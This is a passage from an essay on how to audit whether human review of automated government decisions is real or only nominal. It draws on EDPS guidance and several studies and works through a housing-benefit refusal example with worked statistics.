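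The EDPS uses Australia's robo-debt system to illustrate the fourth condition. Staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, and in theory they had the understanding and power to override them. Many processed the notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Calling this a lack of fitting intentions may make it sound like the staff's personal failing, when managers had set the targets.

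Words like "enough" leave much to judgement, and nobody can observe an intention directly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) focus more on results, assessing oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a human identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the human corrects the system when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, well enough that the two perform better together than either does alone.

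An agency that advertises "human oversight" could mean any of these. If its software passes claims with conflicting income records to a caseworker, the agency has a handover, but this doesn't show that caseworkers spot errors in the other claims.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers, so the caseworker isn't the only person who could have prevented the wrong refusal. In real-time oversight, someone corrects an individual output, as a caseworker does by ringing the employer. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, for example after noticing that the payroll database is often months behind. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, and could order the agency to make that change. An agency with good caseworkers but nobody to act on what they find would pass a test of individual caseworkers.

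As a cautious starting point, the EDPS recommends that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight to it. The EDPS makes clear that this isn't a legal interpretation, but the presumption rightly puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which holds the records that could show otherwise.

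### Time and authority

Workload is the easiest thing to check. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, recommends a maximum number of cases per shift and no other tasks during oversight work. An auditor could compare that maximum with the time a proper review takes, then check how long each file was open.

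The average time per file can mislead. With 200 files a day, one caseworker might spend 2.4 minutes on every file, while another might spend one minute on 180 of them and 15 minutes on each of the other 20. The second caseworker has time to phone some employers, and will probably catch more errors if the 20 are well chosen. The auditor therefore needs to know how review times varied and why some files got more attention.

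A small study of people overseeing an AI grading system also suggests that spreading attention evenly may not work well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or learning where the AI was weak. The study was about how to design the task, so the findings are better evidence of how the work felt than of how many errors each approach caught.

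Time records can't show what a person was thinking about. They are also easy to game, because a caseworker who must keep each file open for five minutes can open ten at once.

A reviewer's authority also needs to be checked against practice. The EDPS checklist covers whether the job description explicitly allows overrides and whether staff can halt the whole system, without reprisals, when they suspect a general fault. The power to halt matters for the payroll problem because a caseworker who can only override individual refusals would have to find the same error again and again.

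An auditor should pick some recent overrides and check whether the applicant got the money or whether a manager or the software reversed the change. The auditor should also count the steps needed to approve and to override a decision, and ask what happened to staff whose overrides turned out to be wrong. An organisation could still pass these checks by keeping a few harmless overrides to show visitors. Reviewers with real authority may also use it badly, as most of the bail judges did.

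### A judgment before the recommendation

Recording the reviewer's own judgment before showing the software's recommendation is a better test of independence. The caseworker reads the file and enters a decision, sees the recommendation, and then makes a final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says delaying the recommendation can reduce automation bias and suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent.

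The records also show how the recommendation affects the reviewer. Suppose an agency later establishes the right answer in 1,000 cases and finds that the software was wrong in 100 of them.

| Who decides | Right when the software was wrong | Right when the software was right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 900 |
| Caseworker, before seeing the recommendation | 60 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 780 |
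| Caseworker, after seeing it | 35 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 890 |

The caseworker initially had the right answer in 60 of the cases where the software was wrong, but in only 35 after seeing the recommendation. That loss is automation bias, and a log of final decisions alone wouldn't show it. The recommendations also helped in many other cases, so the caseworker's total of correct answers rose from 780 to 890. That was still lower than the software's total, so this agency's review would be independent at first but not yet useful.

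A first judgment is less independent if it relies on the same information as the software. If the caseworker and the software both relied on the old payroll entry, their matching answers would look like confirmation even though they came from the same source.

Staff can also defeat the procedure by entering "refuse" every time and waiting for the recommendation. An auditor could spot this from identical or very quick first answers. Applying the procedure to every case would use up much of the time the software was meant to save, but an agency could apply it to a random sample, as long as caseworkers couldn't tell in advance which cases were in it.

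### Known errors

An agency can also insert cases with known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic images of fictional threats to X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one (EDPS, 2025). This helps keep screeners alert when real threats are rare.

Even a small number of inserted cases can expose rubber-stamping. A caseworker who approves all 20 wrong recommendations in a test very probably catches fewer than about 14 per cent of such errors, because someone who caught 14 per cent would miss all 20 only about one time in twenty. But the same test is too small to rank good reviewers. A caseworker who catches 16 of the errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between about 58 and 92 per cent.

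The test also needs correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every inserted error. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturns 2 per cent of right ones scores well on both kinds, but the review may still not help.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
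| 100 | 80 | 18 | 38 |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| 10 | 8 | about 20 | about 22 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but does more harm than good in the last one. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns, review reduces errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

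For this reviewer, more than about 2.4 per cent of recommendations have to be wrong. An agency that improves its software therefore needs to test its review again, even if the reviewers have not changed. The EDPS checklist also recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure after every system update, but its reason is that software changes can make staff training obsolete.

How well such a test detects nominal review depends on which errors the agency inserts. To imitate the housing-benefit applicant's case, the agency would need a test file in which nothing contradicts the outdated payroll entry, and someone to play the applicant or employer when the reviewer calls. Most agencies would find it easier to insert errors that are visible on the screen, but reviewers could score well on those and still miss every outdated payroll entry.

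Managers who want a good result can test reviewers with obvious errors, and staff may learn to recognise test files from details such as odd names or dates. Frequent tests can also make reviewers more alert. That is an advantage if the tests are permanent, but a one-week test before an inspection will overstate what reviewers normally catch. The EDPS also warns that tests must not harm anyone, so the agency has to stop inserted refusals from reaching real people.

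### Checking the overrides

The most informative check is to find out which decisions were right in a sample of real cases. Because the agency has both the software's recommendation and the final decision for each case, auditors can count the errors before and after review. This check comes closest to Gaube and colleagues' idea of effectiveness, and it doesn't rely on artificial errors.

Auditors have to examine approvals as well as overrides. If a caseworker overrides 20 recommendations in 1,000, checking those 20 will show how many were justified, but not how many errors the caseworker missed in the other 980. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent as an example sampling rate and calls for a mix of outcomes. If auditors checked 98 of the 980 approvals and found 4 mistakes, their best estimate would be 40 missed errors, but the true number could plausibly be from about 16 to 98. For a more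 precise estimate, the agency would have to check more files or combine results from many caseworkers.

The auditors also need better information than the reviewer had, or they will repeat the payroll mistake. Uber's use of two reviewers shows that adding people doesn't prove much by itself about whether the review is real. The EDPS distinguishes a second person who checks the first one's decision from two people who decide without seeing each other's answers. Working separately prevents the second person from following the first, but it doesn't give either of them new facts.

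Successful appeals can supply new facts with little extra effort, but only about people who appeal. Some decisions, such as whether someone's hardship is exceptional, have no clearly right answer. For these decisions, auditors can measure how often qualified people agree, but not accuracy.

An organisation can influence the result of an audit by choosing the sample, the auditor or the definition of an error. If it defines an error as a departure from its own rules, it may find no errors in a system whose rules are unfair. Johann Laux, a legal scholar whose proposals the EDPS summarises, recommends limited terms or rotation for auditors, so that they don't become too close to the organisations they inspect.

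Counting overrides takes much less work, which may be why organisations report the count so often. In Spain, an outside audit found that police followed the VioGén system, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about whether officers exercise their own judgement. The 95 per cent figure alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

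A target for overrides would do harm if staff met it by changing decisions at random. The legal tests could create pressure for such a target, because any override, even one that corrects no error, helps a company show that its software isn't decisive. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring override frequency, but lists it beside the error detection rate. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly isn't fit for use.

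### What should the applicant be told?

These checks would help regulators and managers, but the applicant still sees only a name on a letter. Laux proposes that organisations disclose whether human oversight is genuine or merely symbolic, how it works, whether it relies on AI itself, and how it performed in tests. No agency is likely to describe its own review as symbolic, so the specific facts are more useful than the label. The housing-benefit letter might say:

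> Software recommended this refusal because a payroll record shows that you have two jobs. A caseworker spent about two minutes on your file and did not contact your employers. In our last audit, 9 in 100 refusals made after this kind of check were wrong. If you have left one of these jobs, you can send us your final payslip and another caseworker will reconsider the refusal.

The first sentence lets the applicant see the mistake, and the second keeps her from assuming that the caseworker did more than read the file. The audit figure gives her a reason to check the decision even if she trusts the agency. It is also more useful than the reviewers' catch rate, because she can't work out from "our caseworkers catch 80 per cent of errors" how likely a refusal is to be wrong.

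An average error rate can still mislead her. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and 60 of those went to the 150 people who had recently changed jobs. A refusal is then wrong 40 per cent of the time for people who had changed jobs and about 3.5 per cent of the time for everyone else. Given only the overall figure of 9 per cent, the applicant would trust the decision far too much and most other people would trust it too little. An agency that knows where its errors are concentrated should give her the figure for people in her situation or, better, check their payroll records before refusing them.

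There is some evidence about which of these facts would affect people's trust. Telling people that a judge's review was brief made little difference in the court experiments, and telling them that an official analysed every case, not just some, made a modest difference. Stated error rates had a larger effect on job seekers choosing between hiring systems. This suggests that an audited error rate would affect trust more than a description of the caseworker's effort, at least if applicants had something to compare the rate with. But the bail experiment showed that people don't always believe what they read about accuracy.

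None of those experiments gave people a reviewer's true record and measured whether their trust followed it. A trial could do this by comparing letters about well-reviewed and poorly reviewed decisions, with and without the disclosure. The aim would be to increase this difference:

acceptance of well-reviewed decisions − acceptance of poorly reviewed decisions

Suppose that without disclosure, people accept well-reviewed and poorly reviewed decisions equally often, 60 per cent of the time, because the letters look alike. With disclosure, they accept 65 per cent of the well-reviewed decisions and 40 per cent of the poorly reviewed ones. Their trust now depends on the quality of the review, but if the two kinds of decision are equally common, average acceptance has fallen from 60 to 52.5 per cent. An agency that judged the new letter by average acceptance would go back to the old one.

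The trial should also record who appeals. A disclosure that makes everyone more suspicious would prompt more appeals from people who were rightly refused as well as from those who were wrongly refused. One that works as intended would mainly prompt appeals from people who, like the housing-benefit applicant, have a payslip the agency has never seen.
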